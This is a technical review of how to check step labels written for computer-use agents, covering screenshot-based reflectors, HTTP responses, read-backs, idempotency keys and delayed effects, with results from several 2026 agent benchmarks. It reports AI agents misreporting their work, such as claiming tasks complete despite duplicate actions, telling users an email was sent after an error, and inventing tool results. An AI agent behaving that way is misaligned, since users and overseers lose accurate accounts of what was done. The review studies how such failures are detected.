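The researchers checked the reflectors' judgements by hand for one model, GUI-Owl-32B, on OSWorld-Verified, a set of Linux desktop tasks.

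| | Conventional reflector | EFR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of steps | 80.39% | 87.50% |
| Failed runs | 223 | 199 |
| Failed runs traced to a wrong judgement of a step | 61 | 27 |
| – because the reflector misidentified the change | 43 | 14 |
| – because it identified the change but misjudged success | 18 | 13 |

Accuracy rose by 7.11 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement in the lower rows comes from detecting the change correctly, and EFR did little for cases where the model detected the change but drew the wrong conclusion. EFR still misjudged one step in eight, which would be about five wrong verdicts in a 40-step log.

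Better judgements raised the average success rate across four models by 5.94 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 4.95 points on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of Windows tasks. The extra model call made tasks take 15.8 and 13.3 percent longer, respectively. The delay per step was greater (30.8 and 17.7 percent), but the agents needed fewer steps. A checker that reads a log after the run would still need the extra call for each step, but it would not reduce the number of steps.

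The researchers removed or altered parts of EFR one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The full method completed 44.83 percent of tasks in this test.

| Change to the method | Tasks completed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| First stage told the intention | 43.45% | −1.38 |
| No boxes | 42.11% | −2.72 |
| Boxes, but no separate description stage | 38.13% | −6.70 |
| Second stage given the descriptions without the screenshots | 34.25% | −10.58 |

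Hiding the intention helped less than any other part of the design, though the effect was in the expected direction. Because the test used one model and one set of tasks, it is modest evidence that intention bias matters much once a model has to describe each box separately. In the last row, a judge that read only the descriptions did worse than the conventional reflector, which completed 37.86 percent, so the descriptions evidently leave out things that a judge needs.

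In one of the paper's cases, an agent had to enter a course in the Wednesday 12:00 cell of a timetable. It entered the course but also deleted the contents of other cells. The conventional reflector checked the target cell and approved the step. EFR listed all of the changes, detected the missing text and rejected the step, and the agent then restored the text. A label such as "Added the course to Wednesday at 12:00" would have been true of that step but would have hidden the deletions.

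In the second case, an agent had to export a picture as export.jpg and typed the name without properly clearing the old one. EFR correctly identified the new name as export.jpg.jpg, but it attributed the extra suffix to the system, judged it harmless, and approved the wrong file name.

EFR's instructions are also too lenient for a label checker. They tell the model that a correct click sometimes changes nothing visible, as when an agent picks a colour before drawing, and that it can assume success in such cases. This is sensible for an agent that must keep working and will soon find out if the colour is wrong, but a checker that assumed success whenever the screen stayed the same would approve labels it had no evidence for.

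### Reading an action from its effect

Pillai and colleagues tested the reading of screen changes separately from any agent. People carried out office tasks on a Linux desktop while software recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. The recorded input supplied the correct answers. The test has 2,013 instances of two kinds.

In 463 of them, a model has to put three shuffled screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it without being told that one might not belong. The best scores, both from Gemini 3.6 Flash, were 65.1 percent on the ordinary sets and 65.7 percent on those with a screenshot from another recording, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Some models relied on the order in which the screenshots were presented. Between 38 and 46 percent of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated that order.

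In the other 1,550 instances, a model gets screenshots from about a second before and a second after one action and has to identify the action.

| Action | Best F1 for recognising the type of action | Best rate of recovering the exact detail |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | – |
| Text entry | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Drag | 0.76 | – |
| Scroll | 0.72 | 90.9% |
| Key command | 0.66 | 46.4% |

The dashes appear because the test scores clicks and drags by distance on the screen. The score for clicks somewhat overstates how well the models did, because clicks make up 71 percent of the instances and a program that always answered "click" would score 0.83 on them. Drags were harder mainly because models mistook them for other actions. When a model recognised a drag, it usually placed both ends roughly right.

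These scores do not translate directly into an error rate for labels. A log records which action took place and when, so a checker does not have to guess the action or the order of the screens. The screenshots in the ordering task can also be minutes apart. The tests ran in July 2026, before the release of models such as Fable 5.2, and newer models may score higher.

The weak result for key commands still matters for saves, because Ctrl+S is a key command. If a model often can't tell from the screen which keys someone pressed, the screen is poor evidence of what the keys did. A checker with only two screenshots should be suspicious of a confident description of a save.

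For the test's second task, the researchers began with 2,732 candidate pairs of screenshots and kept 1,550. Human reviewers excluded the other 43 percent because the second screenshot did not clearly show the action's effect, or because more than one action could explain the change. Ordinary logs also contain such pairs, and nobody removes them. The 43 percent figure is only a rough guide to how common they are there, but it suggests that checks that use only screenshots should often return "undetermined".

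### Labels written from pairs of screenshots

The same technique can also produce labels. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavior Judge, a system that chooses the best of several attempts by agents at the same task. The system turns each attempt into a narrative, a list of short statements about what each action changed, which is close to a list of step labels.

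For each action, a model receives the action itself, a screenshot from before it and another from three seconds after it (choosing the delay is a separate problem). The software marks where the pointer acted and adds an enlarged view of that area in the second screenshot. The model's instructions are never to assume that an action succeeded without clear evidence on the screen. The paper justifies this rule with the case of an agent that treats a failed click on "Save" as successful.

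The judge then compares the narratives, along with the first and last screenshots of each attempt. When GPT-5 Mini made ten attempts at each task, the attempt the judge chose succeeded 60.2 percent of the time. The success rate was 56.8 percent when a model captioned each screenshot separately, and 56.0 percent when the judge saw only a sample of screenshots. Descriptions of changes were somewhat more useful than descriptions of single screens.

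Behavior Judge's task differs from the one in EFR, where a judge without screenshots did badly. EFR's judge had to decide about one step and could look at two full screenshots. Behavior Judge had to compare ten long runs, and without narratives it had room for only about five screenshots from each. Narratives are a good way to compress a long run, but that doesn't make them a good substitute for the evidence on any one step.

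On 159 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 78.4 percent of the time. People reviewed the 35 disagreements and found the judge wrong in only 12, which raised its accuracy to 92.8 percent. They did not review the choices that the scripts had approved, so the higher figure may be slightly too high.

Eight of the 12 errors came from false statements in the narratives. In one case, an agent set the vibrancy of a photo to −17.0 when the user had asked for more vivid colours. The model missed the minus sign and wrote that the agent had set it to 17.0. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the enlarged view did little to prevent misreadings of such fine detail.

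The other four involved agents that had worked partly through code. In one task, the user wanted to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". One attempt did this correctly with a script and then stopped. In another, the agent didn't notice that its script had worked and continued the task by clicking. The judge chose the second attempt because its narrative was longer and sounded reasonable. Labels written from screenshots will tend to favour work that is visible on the screen.

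### The circularity objection

A label written from a pair of screenshots cannot be independently confirmed from the same pair. Suppose a model misses a minus sign in the screenshots and writes "Set the vibrancy to 17.0" when the value was set to −17.0. If a checker gives the same model the same screenshots and asks whether the label is true, the model is likely to miss the minus sign again and approve the label. Whatever misled it the first time is still there, so the second reading adds almost nothing.

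Using a different model for the check would help with the minus sign, since another model, or a person, might read it correctly. It would not help with the export dialog if "Save" and "Cancel" leave the same screen behind, because neither the writer nor the checker could tell from the screenshots which button was clicked, and both could make the same wrong guess.

The objection is weaker in two situations. First, screenshots can still contradict a label that a model wrote from them. If the label says that the agent switched the program to dark mode but the pixel difference is empty, the label is wrong, and a pixel comparison can detect the error without a model. Second, many labels do not come from screenshots. The "intent" text in Google's logs, for example, exists before the action runs, so the screenshot taken afterwards is new evidence about it. A checker therefore needs to know what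 the writer of a label had seen, which finished labels rarely record.

Fresh evidence is not always enough either. The model behind *StateAct*'s final check reads the saved data without seeing the agent's account of its work, yet it passed 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. Most of them had the right file in the right place but with wrong values in it. The checking model had gone back to the same source material and misinterpreted it in the same way as the agent. Reading the file would show whether the March invoice reached Documents, but if the checker shares the agent's mistake about which invoice is March's, it will approve the wrong one.

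## Service responses and effects on remote systems

A snapshot of the user's computer does not include the mail provider's servers. The closest evidence of what they did with the invoice is the response they return when the agent clicks "Send" and the browser sends its request. A recorder that stores the browser's network traffic captures both the request and the response. The response is better evidence than the page's "Message sent" notice, which may be an optimistic update, displayed before the server responds.

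### What a status code establishes

Web services respond with a three-digit status code. A code starting with 2 means success, one starting with 4 means something was wrong with the request, and one starting with 5 means the server failed on a request that looked valid. The HTTP standard distinguishes several kinds of success.

| Code | Meaning | What it establishes if the agent uploaded an invoice |
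|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | The server did what this request asked |
| 201 Created | The server created at least one new record | The invoice has a record, at an address that a checker can query |
| 202 Accepted | The server took the request but has not finished with it | The invoice is waiting, and the service may still refuse it |

The 202 code is the weakest evidence of these codes that the work was completed. HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work finishes, so the reply should point to a page that shows the request's progress. If the log ends with a 202 and nobody opened that page, the label "Uploaded the invoice" is undetermined.

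An HTTP 200 response is stronger evidence, but it applies only to one request at one moment. Another user may change the record a second later. The response may also belong to a different request from the one the label describes. Webmail pages often save drafts automatically, and each save gets its own success code, so the traffic around a click on "Send" can contain several 200s unrelated to sending.

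A service can return a success code when part of a request has failed. If an agent asks an invoicing service to email three customers in one request, the service may return 200 for the batch but report in the body of the reply that it sent two messages and refused one. Some replies omit these details. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes services that return 200, or no error, after applying only some of the requested changes. A checker therefore has to read the body and, if it is vague, query the records.

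If a server saves a record and then crashes while preparing its reply, the agent may receive a 500 error even though the write took place. A refusal that names a specific fault, such as an invalid address, is much better evidence that nothing changed.

### From the Send button to the reader

"Emailed the invoice to the accountant" could describe any of five links in a chain, each with its own record.

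| Link | Record that could confirm it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The request left the user's computer | The browser's network log | The user, if a recorder stored it |
| The mail provider accepted the message | The provider's reply and the copy in the Sent folder | The provider, though the user can see both |
| The accountant's mail server accepted it | That server's reply to the provider's server | The operators of the two servers |
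| The message reached the inbox | The contents of the accountant's mailbox | The accountant and the accountant's provider |
| The accountant read it | A reply that discusses the invoice | The accountant, until the reply arrives |

The Sent folder is the most useful record the user can access. The copy there shows the recipient's address, and a checker can download the attachment and compare its hash with that of invoice-march.pdf in Documents, which should match. The copy is imperfect evidence of sending because some desktop mail programs send the message and save the copy in separate steps, and either step can fail while the other succeeds.

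The third link is harder to confirm. A company's mail administrator can often search the provider's delivery log, but someone with a free personal account usually can't. That person can only check that no bounce message has arrived, and one may still come later.

The sender has even less evidence of the fourth link, because a receiving server can accept a message and then file it as spam or quarantine it without telling the sender.

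A read receipt shows only that a mail program opened the message, not that the recipient read it, and many programs let the recipient decline to send one. Some senders use a hidden image that the recipient's program downloads when it opens the message. Certain mail services fetch such images automatically, so the download may not involve a person.

Most readers would probably take "emailed" to cover the first three links, since a message that the accountant's server refused never reached the accountant. A checker on the user's side can usually confirm two of those three.

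### When no reply arrives

Sometimes the browser sends the request and gets no response. The request may have been lost on the way to the provider, or the provider may have received it and sent the message, but the acknowledgement was lost on the way back. Both cases look the same from the user's computer.

This is a version of the two generals problem, a standard result in computer network theory. Two armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. They can win only by attacking together, and their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second general sends a confirmation but can't tell whether it arrived, and so needs a confirmation of the confirmation.

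No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some exchange did, and take the shortest one. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack too, even if the message never arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

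Confirming that a provider accepted an email is easier in one respect than getting two parties to act together, because a single acknowledgement is enough if it reaches the user. But no protocol can guarantee that it will, and if none arrives, the user can't tell whether the provider accepted the message.

An acknowledgement that arrives may also confirm only that a message was delivered, not that the remote system acted on it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the target computer. This was of little use to applications, because a great deal could go wrong between delivery and action. Only the application at the far end could report whether it had acted on the message.

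"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" holds that only the applications at the two ends of a connection can implement certain functions completely and correctly. Safeguards in the network between them can improve performance but can't replace a check at the ends. In the paper's file transfer example, the receiving program reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (similar to a content hash) and returns it to the sender for comparison.

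"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at M.I.T. in which a network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, even though the data had passed the check on every hop, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts. Similarly, an email can get a success reply at every link that appears in the user's records and still end up in quarantine.

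### Read-back, receipts and idempotency keys

A read-back is a query made after a write to find out what the system now holds. It can settle many cases in which an acknowledgement is missing or vague. For example, after an upload returns 201, a checker can query the new record's address and compare the record's number and total with those on the invoice.

Some services return results from a copy or a search index that lags behind the main records, so reading a record by its identifier is usually safer than searching for it. The read-back should also not change the record. Opening a message in a mailbox, for example, normally marks it as read.

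A receipt is a record of the action that the service itself issues, such as a charge number or an order confirmation. It is useful mainly because someone can look up the number later. A more technical kind of receipt is HTTP's ETag, a version tag that many servers attach to the content at an address. When a request stores new content at an address the client has chosen, the server may include an ETag in its success reply only if it saved the content exactly as it arrived. Most receipts provide less assurance, and an order confirmation may mean only that the shop has received the order.

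An idempotency key helps when an agent has to retry a request. Some requests are idempotent, meaning that sending them twice has the same intended effect as sending them once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. If a request isn't idempotent, the client can attach a unique key, and the service carries out the request at most once for that key. If the agent repeats a charge with the same key, the service returns the result of the original charge without charging again.

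If two payment requests carry the same idempotency key and both receive success replies, the service has made only one charge. A checker that counted success replies would wrongly report two.

### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues combined read-back and keys in a layer of software between an agent and its tools. When a reply is ambiguous, the layer waits briefly and tests whether the postcondition holds. There are three possible results:

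- If the postcondition is true, the layer reports success and does not retry.
- If it is false, the layer sends the request again with the same key.
- If the result is unknown, because the record may not be visible yet, the layer waits and tests again.

For an invoice entry, the postcondition covers the invoice number and amount as well as the row's existence.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two tasks. In the first, an agent created a customer, activated the account and sent one welcome message. In the second, it updated an invoice row and created a matching record. The simulation injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts at three frequencies. They ran each combination of task, frequency and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total. All the agents used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite.

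| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate, no check | Runs with a duplicate, with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the high level, the share of customer tasks that ended in the right state also rose, from 64 to 100 percent. But a fifth of those runs still contained a duplicate, which a check of the final state alone would have missed.

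The comparison makes the layer look better than it is, because the other agents were prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues describe the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their p-values for the customer task at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried succeeded on about 80 percent of tasks, compared with 72 percent for the full version and 58 percent with no check. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding out that the action had already worked.

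### Requests still in flight

A read-back can miss a request that is still on its way when the query runs, and better checking can't remove this limit. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* contains a proof of this and a large test.

Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$. In one world, the service never carries it out. In the other, the service carries it out later, at $t_0 + \delta$. An agent that always completes the task in the first world has to send the request again within some time $T$. Reads can lag behind writes by $\lambda$, as before. If

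$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every read the agent makes before resending returns the same result in both worlds. It therefore resends in the second world too, and the action happens twice. The only escape by checking alone is to know a maximum for $\delta$ and wait until it has passed. Few services publish one.

The test used LIMBO, a simulation of six services, including billing, mail and support tickets. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so no model was needed to judge the outcomes. The 25,930 runs covered nine models and twelve kinds of fault, and most instructions required each action to happen exactly once. The table gives results for the six strongest models on four of the faults.

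| Fault | What the agent saw | What the service did | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | Carried out the request | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | 500 | Carried out the request | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | Carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| Redelivery | Success | Carried out the request twice | 74% |

Strong models handle the standard case almost perfectly because they check the remote state before resending a request. An explicit error misled them more often than no response did. When a request committed late, checking failed because the agent found no change and resent the request while the first one was still in transit.

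Redelivery, in which the network delivers a single request twice, matters most for a label checker because nothing in the log looks wrong. The agent gets one ordinary success reply, and the label "Charged the customer" is true even though the customer has paid twice. The checker can detect this by reading back the recorded charges and counting all that match, instead of stopping at the first.

Lagging reads misled agents even when no request was still in transit. After a lost acknowledgement, agents that read back the state before resending created duplicates in 13.4 percent of runs where reads lagged and 0.8 percent of runs where reads were up to date. Across a wider set of faults, having no way to check a write was safer than having a check that could miss its effect. The strongest models duplicated 13 percent of the writes they could not check and 28 to 31 percent of the non-idempotent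 writes they could check. When they could not check, they usually asked the simulated human operator.

Waiting worked when the delay was short and fixed. When late commits arrived after 90 seconds, a layer that waited 120 seconds before reading brought the rate of success without duplicates to 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour brought the rate to only 84 percent.

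Keys worked better, although only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed protection accepted one at first. When the researchers added key support to all eleven, the agents attached keys in 98 percent of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for its retry, and both produced duplicates.

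The researchers also tested a layer like the one built by Mansoor and colleagues. It made almost no difference to strong models, which were already checking. A more elaborate version included a message to the model that the layer would verify before any identical retry. This version helped the weakest model but made GPT-6 Sol less careful. Under late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator in 3 percent of runs instead of 12, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. The promised verification couldn't detect requests in flight either.

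Agents seldom reported these problems. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. In 90 percent of those runs, the agent's final report listed the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain. The services were simulated and the faults were deliberate, so these rates do not measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

A checker that works from a log has an advantage over these agents because it doesn't have to resend anything. If a read-back finds no message, the checker can return "undetermined" and look again later.

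### Failed calls reported as success

Some false labels can be caught without a read-back, because the log already contains a service response that contradicts them. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models find an agent's dangerous mistakes, has a category called "state false report" for cases in which a tool returns a failed, unfinished, partial or unknown outcome and the agent reports success. In one example, an email tool returns an error because the recipient's address is invalid, and the agent tells the user that it sent the email. In others, the agent says it submitted an order that is still a draft, or reports that five files uploaded when only three did.

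For checking labels, the category is too broad. The email error contradicts the label "Sent the email", but a timeout would leave it undetermined.

The test contains 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. The researchers made most of the risky runs by having a model insert one to three mistakes into a safe run, and people then checked the result. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a macro-F1 of 80 percent at judging whether a whole run was unsafe, against 91 percent for people. When models also had to find the risky steps and name which of twelve kinds of mistake each one was, the best F1 in the main comparison was below 37 percent, against 73 percent for people. A step counted as found if the answer was within three steps of it.

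Those scores cover all twelve kinds of mistake, and false reports are probably among the easier ones. Wang and colleagues group them with other mistakes about what the agent has done so far, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified 47.4 percent and GPT-5.5 24.1 percent. Newer models may do better, but having a model read the whole log would still be an inefficient way to find such errors. A program can match each label with the replies to the actions it covers and flag any label that reports success after an error. A model or a person then has to read only the flagged steps, some of which will be harmless because the agent retried and succeeded.

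### Effects beyond any local recorder

Some effects leave no record that the user can query. For example, when an agent emails an invoice to an accountant, a rule in the accountant's mailbox may forward it to a bookkeeping program, which then schedules a payment. The rule, the forwarded copy and the scheduled payment all belong to the accountant's firm, so even a complete record of the user's computer and mail account would contain none of them. Reading state back through a service is similarly limited, since it returns only the fields that the service shows to the user's account.

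Checking labels about payments also depends on third parties. If the label is "Paid the supplier", the user's bank can confirm that money left the account, but the supplier's bank holds the record of its arrival. The simplest check may be to ask the supplier. In LIMBO, every case could be checked against the hidden ledger because the researchers had built all six services. With real services, the records are spread among organisations that have no obligation to share them.

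When a checker can't verify part of a claim, it can still report the last event it confirmed. For the March invoice, that might be "The mail provider accepted a message to accounts@hartley.example with invoice-march.pdf attached". This is less satisfying than "Emailed the invoice to the accountant", but it helps the user work out what to ask the accountant.

Deletions are especially hard to confirm from outside the service. An HTTP request to delete a record asks the server to stop making it available at that address, but the HTTP standard does not specify whether the server must destroy the data. If an agent labels a step "Deleted my account data" and a read-back returns "not found", the record is no longer available at that address, but the company may still have the data in a backup.

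## Effects that arrive after the step

A checker can query the right record too soon. Many webmail services display "Message sent" as soon as the agent clicks "Send", but hold the message for a few seconds so that the user can cancel it. If the recipient's mail server refuses the message, the bounce notice may arrive minutes or even days later. A snapshot taken one second after the click can't show whether the user will cancel the message or the server will refuse it.

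### Four kinds of delay

A delayed effect is a change that happens or becomes visible only after the step's second snapshot. The delay can have four different causes.

| Cause of the delay | Example label | What an immediate snapshot may show | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen is still drawing | "Opened the invoice list" | A blank page | The page failed to open |
| A job is still running | "Exported the yearly report" | No file, or half of one | The export failed |
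| A copy is not yet up to date | "Emailed the invoice to the accountant" | A Sent folder without the message | Nobody sent the message |
| The consequence comes later by design | "Cancelled the subscription" | An active account | The cancellation failed |

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured how long desktop screens kept changing after an agent's actions. The median was 1.22 seconds and the mean was 2.14 seconds, but the slowest one percent took about 16 seconds or more.

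Running jobs include any request that got a 202 reply and the delivery of an email after the provider accepts it. With email, an early check tends to produce a false success rather than a false failure, because the checker finds no bounce notice yet and concludes that the message arrived.

The third cause is eventual consistency, in which a read lags behind a write because the service updates one copy of its data first and the others later. In the simulated services of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a search of the Sent folder lags by two minutes, and one social platform's list of posts lags by three.

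Knowing the lag did not help the agents much. In 123 runs, a request timed out, the service carried it out late, and the agent waited at least a minute before sending it again. All of these runs ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the documented lag to pass, but they counted from the error message, while the lag starts only when the service makes the change. A label checker has the same problem, since it rarely knows when the service made the change.

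In the fourth case, the effect comes later because the agent scheduled it. If the agent schedules the invoice email on Friday for Monday at nine, the message should not be in the Sent folder on Friday. The label "Scheduled the email" can be checked that day, but "Emailed the invoice" is not yet true. The undo window also delays sending, but only very briefly, and the page already shows the message as sent.

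### How long to wait before doubting a label

Suppose a checker looks for an effect at time $t$ after the step and does not find it. Let $p$ be the fraction of such steps that succeed, and $F(t)$ the fraction of successful effects that are visible by time $t$. Either the step succeeded and its effect is late, which happens in a fraction $p(1-F(t))$ of cases, or the step failed, which happens in a fraction $1-p$. The chance that the unseen effect is still coming is therefore

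$$\frac{p\,(1-F(t))}{p\,(1-F(t)) + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.95$ and the checker waits long enough for 90 percent of successful effects to appear ($F = 0.90$), a step whose effect has not appeared still has a $0.095/0.145$, or about 66 percent, chance of having succeeded. A checker that returned "contradicted" at that point would be wrong about two times in three. At $F = 0.99$ the chance falls to about 16 percent. Failure becomes more likely than a late effect only when $F$ exceeds about 0.947.

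More reliable steps need longer waits. If 99 percent of steps succeed ($p = 0.99$) and 99 percent of successful steps show their effect within the wait ($F = 0.99$), a step with no recorded change by the end of the wait still has about a 50 percent chance of having failed, because failures are about as rare as successes whose effects arrive later.

The next table applies the formula to two sets of measured delays, again with $p = 0.95$. The first set is the settling times from Su and colleagues, assuming the effect appears just as the screen settles. The second is the delays of late requests in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, which ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming reads are up to date.

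| Delay | Time waited | $F(t)$ | Chance that an unseen effect is still coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen settling | 1.22 seconds | 50% | 90% |
| Screen settling | 15.8 seconds | 99% | 16% |
| Late request | 1 minute | 12% | 94% |
| Late request | 5 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| Late request | 1 hour | 82% | 77% |

The researchers chose the delays in the second set, so those rows don't describe any real service, but they show that an hour without a recorded change can be weak evidence that a step failed.

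The formula assumes that $p$ and $F$ come from similar steps under similar conditions, and a busy server can change both. It also assumes that the checker can see the effect once it appears and that the effect stays visible. A failed step must produce neither a change that looks like success nor an error message, which would be more direct evidence than a missing effect. If the effects of some successful steps never enter the observation boundary, $F$ levels off below 1, after which waiting longer doesn't help.

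Few services publish their delays, so a checker would usually have to estimate $F$ from its own logs. If the recorder always stops recording after ten seconds, for example, every effect that arrives later counts as a failure. The checker then overestimates $F$ and underestimates $p$, and both errors make it stop waiting too early.

The same reasoning applies to bounces. Suppose 2 percent of messages bounce and 90 percent of bounces arrive within an hour. If none has arrived by then, the chance that one is still coming is $0.002/0.982$, or about 0.2 percent. This doesn't show that the message was delivered, because a quarantined message may produce no notice.

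### Fixed waits, settling, polling and notifications

The simplest way to record a delayed effect is to wait a fixed time before taking the second snapshot. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, the original version of OSWorld-Verified, the pause after an action ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. The snapshot can show a half-drawn screen if the pause is too short, or miss a notice that has already disappeared if it is too long.

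XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes work on some 300 reported faults in the benchmark, including some caused by fixed timing in task set-up. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the set-up script pressed the Down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. This works only if the word processor has already opened the document with the cursor on the first line. If the document is still loading, the task starts in the wrong state, and a checker could attribute to the agent a fault that occurred before its first action.

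XLANG Lab changed the command that opens files so that the script waits for it to finish, and adjusted the pauses for different types of cloud machine. On some machines LibreOffice, the office suite in these tasks, had taken a minute to open on first launch, so a pause that was long enough on one machine could be far too short on another. The lab does not say how many of the faults came from timing.

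A second method is to wait until the screen stops changing. This adapts to slow machines, but a page may pause halfway through loading, and a blinking cursor or an animated advertisement may never stop. A still screen also doesn't show whether the server has finished, since the webmail page can be still during the undo window, before the message is sent.

Polling means checking the postcondition repeatedly until it holds or a deadline passes. It suits file and database checks because it can stop as soon as the effect appears, and the deadline can come from the formula above. It works badly if each check requires a model call. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that involve waiting for an event on a simulated website. In one version, the agent slept for a chosen time and then looked again. In the other, it called a function that watched the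 page for a condition and woke the agent when the content changed. With GPT-5.4 and tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the sleeping agent cost $4.65 and completed 56 percent of tasks, while the agent with the watching function cost $0.48 and completed 69 percent. A label checker can poll with ordinary code, so it can avoid most of that cost.

In twenty of those tasks, the event never happens, and an agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these twenty, an agent could pass many tasks by always announcing the event just before time ran out. A checker that returned "supported" whenever its deadline passed would likewise be right only when the expected effect had occurred.

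The service or the operating system can report a change when it happens by sending an event notification, such as a bounce notice. Notifications remove the need to guess an interval, but they can get lost, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order. It is sensible to treat a notification as a prompt to read the record, and to read the record at the deadline anyway if none has come.

### NightWatch

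Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a system that determines when a computer-use agent should look at the screen. Its watcher, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, monitors ten frames a second while the agent's much larger model does the reasoning.

After an action, the software waits until the pixels have not changed for 0.3 seconds. The watcher then estimates the probability that the screen has settled and the probability that something is still loading. The agent gets its next screenshot if the first is at least 99 percent and the second is below 50 percent. Otherwise the software waits longer, up to ten seconds. NightWatch also interrupts the agent's reasoning when a new dialog, error or page appears, and discards a click if its target has moved or vanished.

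To create the training labels, the researchers took recorded runs and marked a moment as settled if the screen did not change significantly during the following second. A validation test checked the watcher 0.3 seconds after actions that had not yet changed anything visible. The watcher correctly classified 183 of 196 final screens as final, and wrongly classified the screen as final at 1 of 201 moments when a change was still coming.

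The main test used 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, with three runs of each.

| | Fixed waits | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Time per task outside the agent's reasoning | 197.4 s | 132.7 s |
| Steps based on a screenshot of a screen still changing | 9.6% | 2.6% |

The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between runs, so the gain was in time and cleaner screenshots. Total time per task fell by only 8 percent because most of that time is spent on reasoning. A version that relied only on whether the pixels were still spent 179.8 seconds outside reasoning, compared with 113.1 seconds for NightWatch in a comparable run.

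With NightWatch, completion on 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent for the larger of two agents and stayed at 34.7 percent for the smaller one. NightWatch did slightly worse than fixed waits on the ten tasks about short-lived notices (33.3 against 36.7 percent). Some notices disappear before the agent can reason about them.

Checking a recording is easier than NightWatch's task because the checker doesn't need to predict whether a screen has settled. It can use the last stable frame before the agent's next action, provided the recorder kept the later frames and the agent didn't act again before the screen settled. But one second without change is too short a test to catch an optimistic update that the page reverses after three seconds.

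### When the agent's information is out of date

A delay can also make the "before" state in a comparison out of date. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which a record changes after the agent has read it. In one task, a clinic moves a session to another location while the agent is filling in a booking form. The agent can still open the original record, but it gets no prompt to do so.

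Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 clinic bookings when the confirmation page added no information. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder with a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the current location. In a second task, an insurer changes a policy's limit before the agent approves a claim. Opus 5 checked the policy again unprompted and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, which rose to 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions give no similar hint, which may partly explain why Opus 5 did better on the insurance task. The samples are small, and each model attempted each case once per condition.

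For a checker, the lesson is to compare each claim with the record as it stood when the agent acted. The correct payment in the insurance task is

$$\min(\text{amount claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

Suppose a customer claims €900 with a €100 deductible, and the limit drops from €1,000 to €600 just before approval. The correct payment is €600. An agent using the old limit would approve €800, and a checker using a snapshot from the start of the run would wrongly accept that amount. A checker can also reject a correct step if it uses a snapshot taken too late. If someone edits the March invoice in the invoicing program a week after it was exported, the PDF will no longer match the invoice, although the export was correct at the time.

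Agents also act without waiting for the results they need. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two or three tasks at once and delayed the replies from their tools. Weaker models often continued before a reply arrived and made up values based on what they assumed it would contain. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38 percent of the task sets. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the error is worth looking for in a log. If an agent attaches a report while the export is still running, a step labeled "Attached the yearly report" may have attached last year's file.

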